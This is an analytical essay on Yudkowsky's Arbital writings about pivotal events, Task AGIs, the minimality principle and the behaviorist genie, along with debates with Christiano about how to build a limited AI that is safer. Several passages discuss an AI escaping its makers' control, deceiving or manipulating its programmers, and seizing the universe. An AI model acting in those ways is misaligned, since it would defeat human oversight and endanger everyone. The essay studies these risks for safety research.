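In the discussion of *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a commenter brought up Yudkowsky's figure of 75% for the claim. Two independent arguments that each had an even chance of being right would give this figure, since both would fail a quarter of the time. This is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky gave no separate figures.

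The figure came up because the participants disagreed about how much Yudkowsky was claiming. He had argued that sufficiently optimized agents would appear coherent, meaning roughly that they would choose as if maximizing a single measure of value. One participant had taken him to mean that any intelligent agent must do this. Another answered that Yudkowsky distinguished between being intelligent and being highly optimized. The 75% fits this answer, since someone who thought coherence was mathematically necessary would be unlikely to allow a 25% chance of an exception.

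The participant who thought the claim deserved more than 95% reasoned that nobody comes upon a powerful agent by chance. The same participant questioned the counterexample because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, are already highly optimized. On this reading, Yudkowsky's counterexample would be an instance of his claim. Readers on Yudkowsky and Bagiński's page had similar trouble with the words "strong" and "general", and one doubted that a limited genie would have gone through such optimization.

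The exception matters for the open problem because an AI that runs known algorithms and doesn't improve itself is what the second of Yudkowsky's three conditions calls for. If he gave the claim a 75% probability, he left about a 25% chance that the relevant AIs would include this kind, which might be easier to make safe, though he still had no task for it.

### The machine, its permissions or the plan

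Yudkowsky's definition names the agent's power and the tasks it may perform, but his oracle example shows that relevance depends on the plan for using the agent. He writes that an oracle that outputs only verified proofs is "not yet" relevant, until someone can describe theorems whose truth would be a game-changer. If somebody thought of such a theorem tomorrow, the oracle would become relevant without any change to the machine or its permissions. He calls building the oracle in the hope that somebody else will find the theorem a "hail Mary step in the plan".

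The reader's objection about cost is another reason to think that an AI's relevance depends partly on its competitors. A safe AI that is ten times as expensive might save the world if its makers were years ahead of everyone else, but achieve little otherwise.

Whether an AI is relevant to bad outcomes depends on its power and whether its makers can confine it, not on a human plan for using it. An AI that escaped their control could kill everyone regardless of which tasks they had authorized. A superintelligence permitted to work only on the Riemann Hypothesis would be irrelevant under the part of the definition about authorized tasks. It would be relevant under the later sentence about bad outcomes, unless its makers could enforce the restriction.

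"Relevant" thus describes a plan when the question is whether an AI could help, and a machine when the question is whether it could do harm. Yudkowsky never separated these uses, which is probably why the term was awkward. It was most useful as a demand that anyone who proposes a safe AI explain what people would do with it.

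## What did the original "pivotal event" page say, and what did it rule out?

Yudkowsky's page on pivotal events classified events instead of machines or plans, which avoided some of the trouble with "relevant". It defined a pivotal event as one that "will make a large difference a billion years later", and he was thinking particularly of the development of sufficiently advanced AIs. An event could make that difference by settling a win or a loss, drastically changing the probability of either, or changing the conditions that would later decide between them. The difference could be good or bad, so an AI killing everyone was as pivotal as an AI saving everyone.

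This wording comes from the online comment of November 2021, which also preserves Yudkowsky's lists of examples and two short passages on limited AI and advanced agents. His explanation of why people should use the term narrowly, including the grant example and the card game below, survives only in the rewritten text. The passages that appear in both versions are nearly identical apart from the substituted terms, so the rest is probably old too, with some changes of vocabulary, though the comment isn't enough to confirm this.

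Almost nothing people do now would still matter in a billion years. If Yudkowsky is right about the two stable states, it would still matter which state life from Earth reached, and with what goals. The time span therefore picks out events that affect the final state, without anyone having to predict the history in between.

### The three lists

Yudkowsky gave six examples of pivotal events:

- Someone builds an AI without aligned values, and it takes over the universe.
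- People enhance human intelligence so much that the best enhanced humans are qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest of the others.
- People upload human minds and run them at speeds closer to those of an AI.
- Someone prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with an acceptable amount of collateral damage.
- Someone develops nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other achievements on the list.
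- A very detailed scan of a human brain reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and this rapidly leads to a misaligned AI modeled on the brain.

The AI takeover and the brain scan are disasters, and the other four are mostly things that a well-meaning project might try to do.

The page's five non-pivotal events include curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Another is an extremely expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points but doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart. In the last, robotic cars make professional drivers' skills less valuable, and bad monetary policy and labor regulations keep the drivers from finding new work.

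Yudkowsky counts nanotechnology as pivotal but not a billion dollars, although both are only means to something else and the money could pay for a lot of alignment research. The difference is presumably the "direct route" he requires. The operators of the nanotechnology would already know what to do next, while the investor would still have to find something worth buying.

Yudkowsky gave no reasons for his two borderline cases. One is a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. About 9% of people score that high on the usual scale, so the therapy would make this group roughly eleven times as large. But it would add nobody at the very top, and his other examples suggest that he expected the people there to solve alignment.

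The other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring "dangerous" technologies. If such a government could stop everyone from building a hostile superintelligence, it would achieve an event on the pivotal list. The quotation marks around "dangerous" may reflect Yudkowsky's doubt, because the regime would help only if officials watched the right technologies. It would also have to last, and he didn't expect humanity to coordinate on AI indefinitely. So "borderline" seems to express uncertainty about whether the regime would work.

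One reader of the rewritten page inferred that destroying every chip factory on Earth would also be borderline, and that every good pivotal outcome depends on solving the alignment problem. The second inference goes too far, because sufficiently enhanced humans are on the list and people might produce them biologically before anyone solves alignment.

### Did "pivotal" replace "relevant"?

Yudkowsky probably created the page on relevant agents before the one on pivotal events. Arbital gave each page a short identifier. "Relevant powerful agent" is 2s, related strategy pages are 2y and 2z, and the page on pivotal events is 6y. If the software assigned identifiers in order, the "relevant" page came well before the "pivotal" one. This is only an inference, because the surviving copies don't include a creation date for either page. The identifiers also don't show when he started using either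 word in conversation.

Other evidence fits this order. Yudkowsky remarked on Arbital that a better word than "relevant" might help, which would make little sense if he had already settled on one. The rewritten "pivotal" page also describes an imagined debater who loses an argument about an event's importance, then insists that the event could still be "relevant". Yudkowsky may have seen people stretch the older word and wanted one he could protect from that.

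But "pivotal" didn't entirely displace "relevant". The older pages kept their titles, and "relevant" describes agents while "pivotal" describes events. Yudkowsky connected agents with events on the original page by describing an advanced agent as one with "enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event, positive or negative". Using a single word for wins and losses made sense because an AI that can save the world can probably also destroy it, and its makers have to worry about both.

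The single word was inconvenient for other purposes because, like the word it replaced, it covered both good and bad outcomes. When Yudkowsky restated the open problem about limited AI on the same page, he had to ask for a "pivotal positive accomplishment", because "pivotal" alone would have included the end of the world.

### Guarded terms

The original definition already called "pivotal" a guarded term. As Arbital's *guarded definition* page explains, someone who expects others to stretch a concept reserves a term for the narrow meaning, and stretching that term afterwards is "an unusually strong discourtesy". New cases count only if they clearly fit the definition and the people who reserved the term agree that they do.

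In the example there, Alice argues that shoppers are natural objects that select food, so consumer choice in a supermarket is natural selection. She concludes that a program in evolutionary biology should fund her paper on watching people buy food. Bob and his colleagues respond by using "ecologically natural selection" for what happens among birds breeding in the wild. Alice may keep using "natural selection" as she likes, but it would be extremely rude of her to argue that supermarkets are also cases of ecologically natural selection, since Bob coined the term to exclude them.

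In 2022, in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one participant objected that a writer can't make something rude by declaring it so, because rudeness requires wider social agreement. The participant had never heard of guarded terms and suspected that the people who wrote the pages had made the idea up. Another participant asked how a field could otherwise get technical terms with precise meanings, if ordinary use always makes those meanings less precise. A milder suggestion was to ask readers not to use the term in the wider sense, and to pass the request on.

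The objection is right about manners, since most people who hear "pivotal act" never agreed to any rule about its use. But Yudkowsky had a practical reason to want a narrow word. People can't decide whether a proposal would change humanity's overall situation if the word for such a change also covers smaller ones.

He could have chosen a word whose meaning was harder to stretch. "Pivotal" is an ordinary English word for something important, whereas Bob's phrase is long and odd enough that people are unlikely to use it by accident. A participant in the same discussion proposed deriving the name from the definition, as in "gigayear benefit". Others suggested acronyms, or using more words when the context calls for them. The post's author agreed that whoever invents jargon should pick a term that keeps its meaning in ordinary conversation.

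The safeguard doesn't seem to have worked. The same author thought that most people had picked up "pivotal act" from context without reading the page. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, an introduction to the collection on LessWrong, gives the term as an example of a misunderstood idea.

### The paper about robotic cars

Yudkowsky's main reason for guarding the term concerns research funding. Suppose a funder worries that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers know they could finish a paper on robotic cars and unemployment among truckers, or on who is legally liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. They don't know whether they could make progress on keeping an AI smarter than themselves safe. So they are tempted to propose the easier paper and look for a connection to the funder's worry afterwards.

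In the example, the applicant argues that a paper about truckers helps to prevent the end of the world. The applicant's reasoning is that AI will cause unemployment, which could slow the world's economic growth. Slower growth would make countries more hostile to each other, which would make an AI arms race harder to prevent.

None of these steps is absurd, but the effect shrinks at each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the paper reduces unemployment from AI by 1%, that this unemployment causes 1% of the slowdown, that the slowdown causes a tenth of the hostility between countries, and that the hostility causes a tenth of the danger of an arms race. The paper then reduces the danger by one part in a million.

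The applicant can still point out that a millionth is more than nothing. If the future could contain 10^58 lives, as in the estimate of the cosmic endowment quoted earlier, raising the chance of a win by a millionth would be worth 10^52 lives. But almost any project could claim some such benefit, so the figure doesn't help the funder choose between projects. Yudkowsky answers that a possible non-zero effect on astronomical stakes is different from a game-changing one. The funder should look for the largest gains that are easiest to get.

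Yudkowsky thought that many strained arguments that an event is pivotal relied on its adding to a large pool of good things with many other inputs. Unemployment among truckers is one factor among many in economic growth, and the provability oracle's theorems are one input among many to mathematics. A machine that uploaded researchers would be different because there would otherwise be no uploads. The test is how much the world with the event differs from the world without it.

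Yudkowsky called the applicant's argument a "bait-and-switch" because people establish the importance of AI safety by talking about an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips, then switch to work whose effect on such outcomes is doubtful. He conceded that the truckers' unemployment would be bad. But he wrote that even after a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately ran over pedestrians, "Humanity buries its dead, picks itself up, and moves on." Such a disaster might influence how people develop AI, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

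The argument also depends on what other people would do anyway. Yudkowsky expected the most important problems to be neglected partly because they are frightening to work on. A researcher who tries to describe a self-modifying AI that provably keeps its goals may get nowhere, while one who sets out to write a paper on robotic cars knows in advance that it can be done. Without a guarded concept, he thought, a fund for AI safety would end up paying for standard research that academics would have done without it. Even if the harder problem is impossible, he wrote, the robotic-cars paper makes sense only if no other neglected, tractable work would contribute more.

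The reasoning is sound as advice to a funder, but Yudkowsky had an interest in the conclusion. MIRI was working on self-modifying AIs that keep their goals, so a standard that excluded the robotic-cars paper also favored his institute's research. For that research to matter, a theorem about stable goals would also have to lead to a usable design, a project would have to adopt the design, and the project would have to finish before a careless rival. He could reply that few people worked on alignment, so each contribution counted for more. But someone working directly on preventing an AI arms race could say the same if few others were doing it.

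### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky used a card game to answer a different argument, that companies will develop voice-operated assistants instead of general AIs because that's what most consumers want. He replied that developing assistants doesn't stop anyone from developing general AI later.

In the game, a dealer turns over cards from a deck until an ace appears. Aces stand for superintelligences, with red aces as wins and black aces as losses. All the other cards stand for lesser AIs, such as programs that play chess or trade stocks. However many of these the dealer turns over, the game continues and an ace eventually comes up.

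Suppose the deck has 1,000 cards and ten of them are aces, one red and nine black. Each ace is equally likely to come up first, so the chance of a win is 10%. On average, the first ace is about the 91st card. If someone adds another 1,000 ordinary cards, the average wait grows to about 182 cards, but the chance that the first ace is red is still 10%. Dealing at half the speed doesn't change that chance either. The only way to improve the odds is to change the aces. If someone turns eight of the black aces red, the wait stays the same and the chance of a win rises to 90%.

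Yudkowsky classified cards by whether they change the game in this way. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A joker that permanently keeps all aces out is astronomically significant but not necessarily good, presumably because it would also prevent the win. A card that makes the dealing 1% faster or slower is not significant, and neither is one that adds or removes an ordinary card. He also excluded a card that changes how many ordinary cards are red.

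This last exclusion assumes that the colors of different cards are independent, so that making more of the ordinary cards red has no effect on the aces. Making ordinary cards red presumably means making lesser AIs turn out better. Someone who expects methods for controlling weak AIs to carry over to strong ones would say that the colors are linked, and the metaphor contains no argument against this.

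### Slowing the deal and stopping it for a while

The game is in tension with the list of pivotal events. A slightly slower deal doesn't count as pivotal, but preventing hostile superintelligences does, even temporarily. In the game, temporary prevention would be a card that holds back every ace for the next few hundred cards. When the aces returned, one in ten would still be red, so the chance of a win would still be 10%. If the cards never changed, a temporary halt would be worth no more than a slower deal.

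A halt helps only if people use the time to improve the odds that the first ace is a winning one. Suppose that alignment research raises the chance of a win by one percentage point a year, starting from 10%, and that the first ace will come in 20 years. The chance will then be 30%. Dealing 1% more slowly delays the ace by about ten weeks, which adds a fifth of a percentage point. A halt of 50 years adds 50 points and brings the chance to 80%. On these assumptions Yudkowsky was right to dismiss the slower deal and count the halt, but the two differ only in degree. The game doesn't show this because the odds in it don't improve while the players wait.

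Under the original definition, the halt may have counted as the third kind of pivotal event, a change in the conditions that later determine a win or a loss. The corresponding sentence in the rewrite mentions only events that settle a win or drastically increase its probability.

Participants in the 2022 discussion disagreed about the same point. The post objected to people stretching "pivotal act" to cover "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". One participant replied that a delay can be pivotal if it is paired with a way of turning the extra years into a good long-term outcome. Six years would be enough if a second plan would produce a win provided that humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived. Otherwise, the plan would have to let people delay for as long as they needed. The participant preferred open-ended plans because predictions that people will manage something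 very new within a fixed number of years often fail.

Another participant's usual example of a pivotal act was to delay AGI by ten years and use the time to solve alignment. They expected the problem to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, though not easy enough to solve with a lead of about six months. The post's author answered that the people who called delays pivotal had no such second step in mind, and had seemed surprised to learn they needed one.

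### Eighty small gains

Yudkowsky wrote that a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal", because it would not qualitatively change the game. This is hard to reconcile with expected value. A gain of one percentage point is worth one eightieth as much as the gain from a pivotal card that raises the chance from 10% to 90%. Eighty projects that each add one point would together achieve as much as the pivotal card, if the points add up. Funders who care only about the chance of a win should then prefer the small projects if each costs less than an eightieth as much as the pivotal one. Yudkowsky didn't say how large a gain between one and eighty points must be to count as pivotal.

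Small contributions may not simply add up, and sometimes their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a win requires solving ten separate problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all ten is about 11%. Guaranteeing a solution to one raises it to about 13%, which isn't pivotal. Guaranteeing solutions to all ten raises it to 100%. The first guarantee adds fewer than three percentage points and the last adds 20, though the work may be the same. Whether a contribution looks pivotal would therefore depend on when it was made.

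A critic in the 2022 discussion made a similar point by comparing AI with a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe mostly through many layers of defense that keep one failure from spreading, and only occasionally through a heroic rescue. The critic rejected the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up. A defender of the term replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from there to a good future without major deliberate action. The defender also argued that you can't tell from general lessons about complex systems when a situation is an exception to them. The defender's claims about AI may be true, but they don't follow from the definition of "pivotal". The post's author was unsure who was right, and suggested that people who disliked the concept should drop the term rather than water it down.

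At the end of the rewritten page, Yudkowsky partly conceded the objection from expected value. He granted that nobody would need qualitative judgments about what is pivotal "if we could put solid numbers on the impact of each intervention", but he thought this unlikely. The rule is therefore a precaution for people who can't measure the impact of their work and may want to believe that it matters. If someone's estimates are typically wrong by five points in either direction, a claimed gain of one point could easily be zero or a loss, but a claimed gain of 80 points would still be large.

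However, the precaution protects a funder only from people who exaggerate small contributions, not from those who exaggerate large ones. A search for game-changing events will tend to turn up the plans whose supporters are most overconfident. A plan that would add 80 points if it worked, but depends on ten steps that each have an 80% chance of succeeding, is worth a little under nine points. Its supporters could easily overlook this, since each step looks likely to succeed.

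## What kind of AI was meant to perform a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky also wanted a narrow meaning for "pivotal" because it would help people decide what kind of AI to build. On Arbital, he reduces the problem of limited AI to one "central question": which pivotal act could an AI perform, while leaving other things undone, so that the AI would be much safer to build? Google Maps is safe, but nobody can perform a pivotal act with it. A good answer has to include both a task and a type of AI that could carry it out.

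### Four types of advanced AI

Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* is a short list of the types of advanced AI that people might build. Yudkowsky last edited it in December 2015 and did not mean it to be complete. It has four entries:

- A Task AGI follows a series of orders from its users, each of limited scope.
- An autonomous AGI pursues long-term goals, and neither needs nor accepts further direction.
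- A known-algorithm non-self-improving agent runs on algorithms that its builders understand, and does not rewrite itself.
- An oracle only answers questions.

Bostrom had already described three of these in *Superintelligence*, where he called them genies, sovereigns and oracles. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, drawing on his book, defines a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. Yudkowsky's "Task AGI" is a new name for the genie, though he kept the old word in some other terms. His autonomous AGI is Bostrom's sovereign. A copy of the page on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, includes a warning that "sovereign" here means "self-sovereign" and implies nothing about who governs the world.

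Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* classifies oracles and known-algorithm agents as kinds of Task AGI, so the main choice is between an AI that takes orders and one that acts on its own.

The known-algorithm agent has no counterpart among Bostrom's three. It might get its power from a very large computing cluster. In the example from Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an AI runs algorithms similar to deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, works out how proteins fold and builds nanotechnology, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is solving. Many safety problems would be much simpler because the AI would keep using algorithms its builders understood, but it would lack whatever abilities it could gain by improving itself. Nobody knew whether such an AI could be the first to reach a pivotal level of ability, which is one reason MIRI did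 not restrict its research to this type.

An AI can also change how it thinks without editing its own code. Humans can't rewrite their brains, but we invented calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI dissatisfied with its own way of thinking might build similar tools, and its supervisors might not notice all of them. One reader asked how to classify an agent that keeps replacing its original features with better ones it finds in the data. Its builders would know the learning algorithm but might not understand what it had learned, in which case this type of AI would lose much of its appeal.

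Another commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that self-modification deserved its own category. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI. He argued that if they can control one year's AI systems, using those systems to design the next year's doesn't make control much harder. Yudkowsky replied that AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms would probably not help with alignment at all. His examples included natural selection's creation of humans and Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself somewhat but left Lenat to solve all the problems of control. But nobody designed either process to help with alignment. Christiano granted that progress in alignment may be harder to check by experiment than progress in AI, but did not think this meant AI would be no help.

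### Why a Task AGI might be easier to make safe

Yudkowsky favored a Task AGI for a pivotal act because he expected it to be easier to make safe than an autonomous AGI. Arbital gives four reasons. A Task AGI can ask its users what they want before and during a task. Its builders can limit its powers to what its tasks require, whereas an autonomous AGI would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Each task also ends. Finally, describing one task safely may be simpler than describing everything people value.

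Whether a task comes to an end depends on how the builders write the goal. If an AI's score rises with every car it paints pink, it will never have a reason to stop, and it might eventually fill the universe with pink cars. If its goal is to paint one particular car pink, and further effort adds nothing to the score, it can finish. Yudkowsky (2016) used this example in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems, and wrote that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on them.

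Yudkowsky did not expect a Task AGI to be easy to make safe. An older wording on LessWrong's revision page describes the safety problems of a genie as "plausibly easier, if not easy". The current text says that choosing a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky advised people to think about autonomous AGIs first, list everything that could go wrong, and then check whether each problem became easier for a Task AGI. He feared that people who began with Task AGIs would leave problems off the list.

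The main disadvantage of a Task AGI is what Yudkowsky calls moral hazard, the temptation for its owners to use it for things other people would regard as bad, such as declaring themselves God-Emperor. An autonomous AGI would tempt its makers mostly while they were building it, since afterwards they could no longer change its goals. But they would have to trust it more than themselves in any conflict, and accept having no off-switch except one it chose to keep. The owners of a Task AGI could correct their mistakes, but they could also misuse it at any time.

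Christiano disputed how much safety a Task AGI's dependence on orders would add. Suppose a genie is safe because it consults a human before each decision. Someone then modifies it to consult the human only occasionally, and otherwise to predict the human's answer and act on that. Christiano claimed that the modified version would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it made a bad prediction. Such a prediction would usually have to be glaringly wrong, because hardly anyone would expect a user to give an order that leads to the user's own death. He also thought constant consultation would soon become impractical. If people need advice from AI systems to make each decision, and those systems need decisions from people, the work could grow exponentially.

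Yudkowsky answered that most genies worth building wouldn't be able to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" for each. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. To the human this is an obvious blunder, but the guess was sensible given the AI's evidence. Small errors could also accumulate. If a user gives an important warning about once in a hundred rounds of orders, silence is the best prediction for any single round, so an AI that always acts on the best prediction never receives the warning.

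Yudkowsky's barrel example shows that a reasonable predictor can make a mistake that horrifies its user. Christiano could reply that most such mistakes would be harmless, and that a catastrophe requires an AI that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. Neither of them had a design detailed enough to test. The disagreement matters less for a pivotal act than for ordinary use, because people could accept slow, expensive consultation for a task they had to do only once.

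### The minimality principle

Yudkowsky gave a rule for choosing the task in Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which he last edited in October 2017. He assumed that each small increase in an AI's power makes it slightly more dangerous, and concluded that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs immediately after it from destroying the world "six months later". He didn't explain the six-month figure, which seems to stand for a short lead over rival projects.

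Yudkowsky judged the danger of a plan by the thinking it requires of the AI, rather than by how risky its actions look. For example, one plan might have an AI write speeches and private messages that persuade every government to shut down its AI projects, while another might have an AI design molecular machines. To write the speeches, the AI has to understand politicians well enough to change their minds, and an AI that can do this can probably manipulate its programmers too. To design the machines, it might need to understand only matter. By Yudkowsky's rule, the machines could therefore be the safer choice, even though they look more dangerous than speeches.

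The same rule applies to the AI's internal searches. Yudkowsky thought it could be dangerous for an AI to search for strategies across all domains, though it might sometimes have to. He suggested a design that usually searches within one domain. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results before the AI went on.

Suppose, for illustration, that each wide search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster. If the dangers are independent, an AI that makes 100 such searches has about a 1% chance of disaster, and one that makes 10,000 has about a 63% chance. But if the AI has the wrong goals, every wide search is dangerous for the same reason, and the first may be enough to cause disaster. Limiting the number of searches would then help mainly by giving the programmers a better chance to notice what the AI is doing.

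Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (last updated in February 2017) describes a similar idea as "don't run the search", in contrast to making sure the search returns the correct answer. An AI that never looks for ways to deceive its users is safer than one that looks for them and then rejects what it finds. But the builders need to know which kinds of thinking are dangerous, and the minimality principle doesn't identify them.

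### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky considered it dangerous for an AI to think about minds. A behaviorist genie is a Task AGI that is barred from modeling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well. According to Arbital, the name refers to B. F. Skinner's behaviorist psychology, from a period when it was considered unprestigious for scientists to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

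The restriction might avoid several problems. An AI that can't model its programmers in detail would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. If it also can't model its own mind in detail, it would have more trouble improving itself. It would avoid what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, in which an AI predicts people by simulating them so accurately that the simulations are themselves conscious and can suffer. It would also not think about distant alien superintelligences. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI's goals depended on what it believed its surroundings most probably were, such beings might influence it without any contact.

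Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* says that to make the restriction work, the builders would need a reliable test for whether a computation is a person. The test would have to cover every model the AI might consider, leave no loopholes and still allow enough ordinary computations for the AI to function. The builders would also need a way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human, even indirectly. This is hard because people affect so much of what an AI might study. An AI that works out why a factory is short of steel may have to reason about the people who run it. Excluding models of aliens should be easier, because nobody has seen any aliens and the AI's other models don't depend on them. The AI would also have to keep all these restrictions when it modified itself.

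Another option is a known-algorithm agent whose human supervisors approve each new subject it wants to study. They could refuse to approve the manipulation of programmers. But Yudkowsky noted that the agent might try to set up a new area of human-modeling once per second. If each check took one minute, sixty people would have to be checking requests at all times.

He called the behaviorist genie one of "fairly few open candidates" for an AI that is safer to build and can still do something game-changing. But most of the other problems of Task AGIs would remain, including how to build an AI that accepts correction. The AI would also have more trouble learning what its users want, even for a single task, because it would not understand minds.

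Christiano objected in the comments that people would be very unlikely to accept such a "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought they might if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and if either one well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the whole world had become well coordinated. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. If an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, he wrote, something is already deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble some other way.

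The second objection is persuasive about manipulation, because an AI that would deceive its programmers as soon as it understood them already has bad goals, and keeping it ignorant only delays the harm. It is less persuasive about mindcrime, because an AI with good intentions could accidentally create conscious simulations while trying to predict what people want.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

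In his early text about the value achievement dilemma, Yudkowsky found no path to victory for a behaviorist genie, one that couldn't model other agents, because it might be unable to identify rival AI projects. But in the same passage on LessWrong, he wrote that the genie might open a path if people could use it to enhance human intelligence without it modeling minds at all.

The page on pivotal acts has an example that fits this exception closely. Users tell a genie that can build molecular nanotechnology to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The genie finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as tests, and the users upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than ordinary humans. The genie only has to copy the physical process of thinking, so it never has to find a rival project or understand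 what a researcher is thinking.

At that speed, one week outside is 10,000 weeks for the researchers, or about 190 years. Together they get roughly 9,600 researcher-years of work in that week. If rivals are six months behind, as in the minimality principle, each researcher gets 5,000 years before the rivals catch up.

Adding up the hours understates the benefit. In one year, 9,600 ordinary researchers would do the same number of researcher-years, but none of them could spend a decade on one idea and then another decade on what follows from it. The uploaded researchers could work through nineteen such decades in a row. Yudkowsky stressed this "unrushed serial research" and thought it could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all of the possible value and one that achieves almost none.

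The extra time would be less useful for experiments. The researchers would wait about fourteen months for an experiment that takes an hour outside, and more than 800 years for a large AI to train for a month on ordinary computers. The example therefore suits research that people can do by thinking, such as the mathematical work MIRI was doing, much better than research that depends on tests of large AI systems.

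Yudkowsky is clear that the uploading wouldn't save the world by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might not succeed. The genie also has to be safe before the fifty uploads exist, so ordinary researchers under ordinary time pressure would have to make a great deal of progress first. The copies have to stay sane too, which Yudkowsky regarded as a research problem in its own right. Arbital has a page on how to describe to a Task AGI a brain simulation accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". Even a perfect copy would be a person living through 190 years in a week, with only 49 colleagues running at the same speed.

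The scans could be dangerous too, because the genie's device might produce much the same information as the brain scan on Yudkowsky's list of disasters. The project would therefore have to keep its data secret. The example also includes no way to stop a rival that is already about to finish. If a hostile superintelligence appeared the next morning, the researchers would have worked for perhaps 15 or 20 years.

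The example of the fifty researchers came up in an online discussion about whether a pivotal act must buy time. The discussion concerned a post, dated 3 October 2024 in LessWrong's *pivotal acts* index, about an AI that shuts down all competing projects. Its author argued that the people in charge might still have to hurry because of pressures within their own situation. One participant objected that an event isn't a pivotal act unless it buys ample time. Another cited the fifty researchers as a counterexample, since Yudkowsky counts uploading them as pivotal although they might fail. But the researchers do get a great deal of time, even though the outside world gets no delay. The example shows that a pivotal act need not stop other projects or guarantee a win, but not that it could leave the people working on alignment as rushed as before.

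### Do tasks that matter require general abilities?

Yudkowsky saw two obstacles to answering his central question well. Most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities, and pursuing most interesting goals safely can require an AI to understand complicated human values. If a pivotal act needs both, an AI that can perform it may be hardly any safer than an AI that can do everything.

Even an ordinary-sounding task, such as curing cancer without bad side effects, requires an AI to know which effects people consider bad, and that depends on nearly everything they care about. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this problem with a low-impact AI that reports any large changes it expects, so that people can judge them. He thought this would be much easier than teaching an AI all of human value, although a careless version could change the whole universe to minimize its measured impact. Christiano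 doubted that it was easier, because he thought an AI could hardly follow an instruction to do no harm without predicting what its user would call a harm.

It is hard to remove a single ability from an AI that has general ones. Yudkowsky observed in his notes on limited AGI that an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones. The behaviorist genie, for example, is meant to avoid modeling minds in detail, but it is extremely good at understanding matter, and brains are made of matter. An AI that can design a device to copy a brain has much of the knowledge it would need to model one. More ability is also useful for almost any goal, so an AI would tend to seek it unless its builders prevented this everywhere it came up.

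The uploading example avoids part of this difficulty. Its users need the genie for one task, its general abilities are mostly about matter, and the fifty researchers make the judgments about values. However, the genie still needs to understand physics and biology far better than humans do. It would be a very powerful AI that doesn't think about minds, and whether that makes it "a whole lot safer" depends on how much of the danger comes from such thinking.

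In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that an autonomous AGI (a "sovereign") would be much harder to build safely than one that takes orders (a "genie"). But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, and in keeping it that way as it changes. In that case, he wrote, going from a genie to a sovereign might add only 1% to the difficulty. A limited AI would then be almost as hard to make safe as an unlimited one, and choosing the right pivotal act would not help much. By 2022 he was more pessimistic, and claimed that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act.

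## How did these ideas appear in MIRI's strategy before 2021?

In 2016 and 2017, MIRI described a plan that closely resembles a pivotal act, but did not use the term. A careful project would build a limited AI, use it to end the immediate danger, and then settle everything else without hurrying. The plan depends on several beliefs about how AI projects compete and how their owners would behave, which Yudkowsky wrote about in four Arbital pages.

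### Races, delays and temptation

In the one-sentence page *AI arms races*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that such races are bad because they cause "competitive races to the bottom on safety". He didn't explain there why competitors would neglect safety, but he gave a reason the following year.

In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. By this estimate, it would take at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least twelve if the reckless project took ten.

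Suppose rivals need four years and a careful project has to finish six months before them, as in the minimality principle. The careful project must then start at least two and a half years before the rivals do. Even with that head start, a project with a 25% chance of success will probably fail.

Yudkowsky argued mostly by comparison with ordinary engineering. Engineers check a space probe with extraordinary care because they can't repair it after launch. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants and could kill 10% of them. These comparisons make it very plausible that extra effort is needed, but several of them concern money, and a rich project could spend more money without taking more time.

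His list of specific precautions fits the claim better. Before letting the AI act, programmers would question it at length about what it expected to happen. They might not be able to rent Amazon's computers, because they wouldn't trust Amazon with the code. If a human has to approve every major step, the human's speed limits the whole project.

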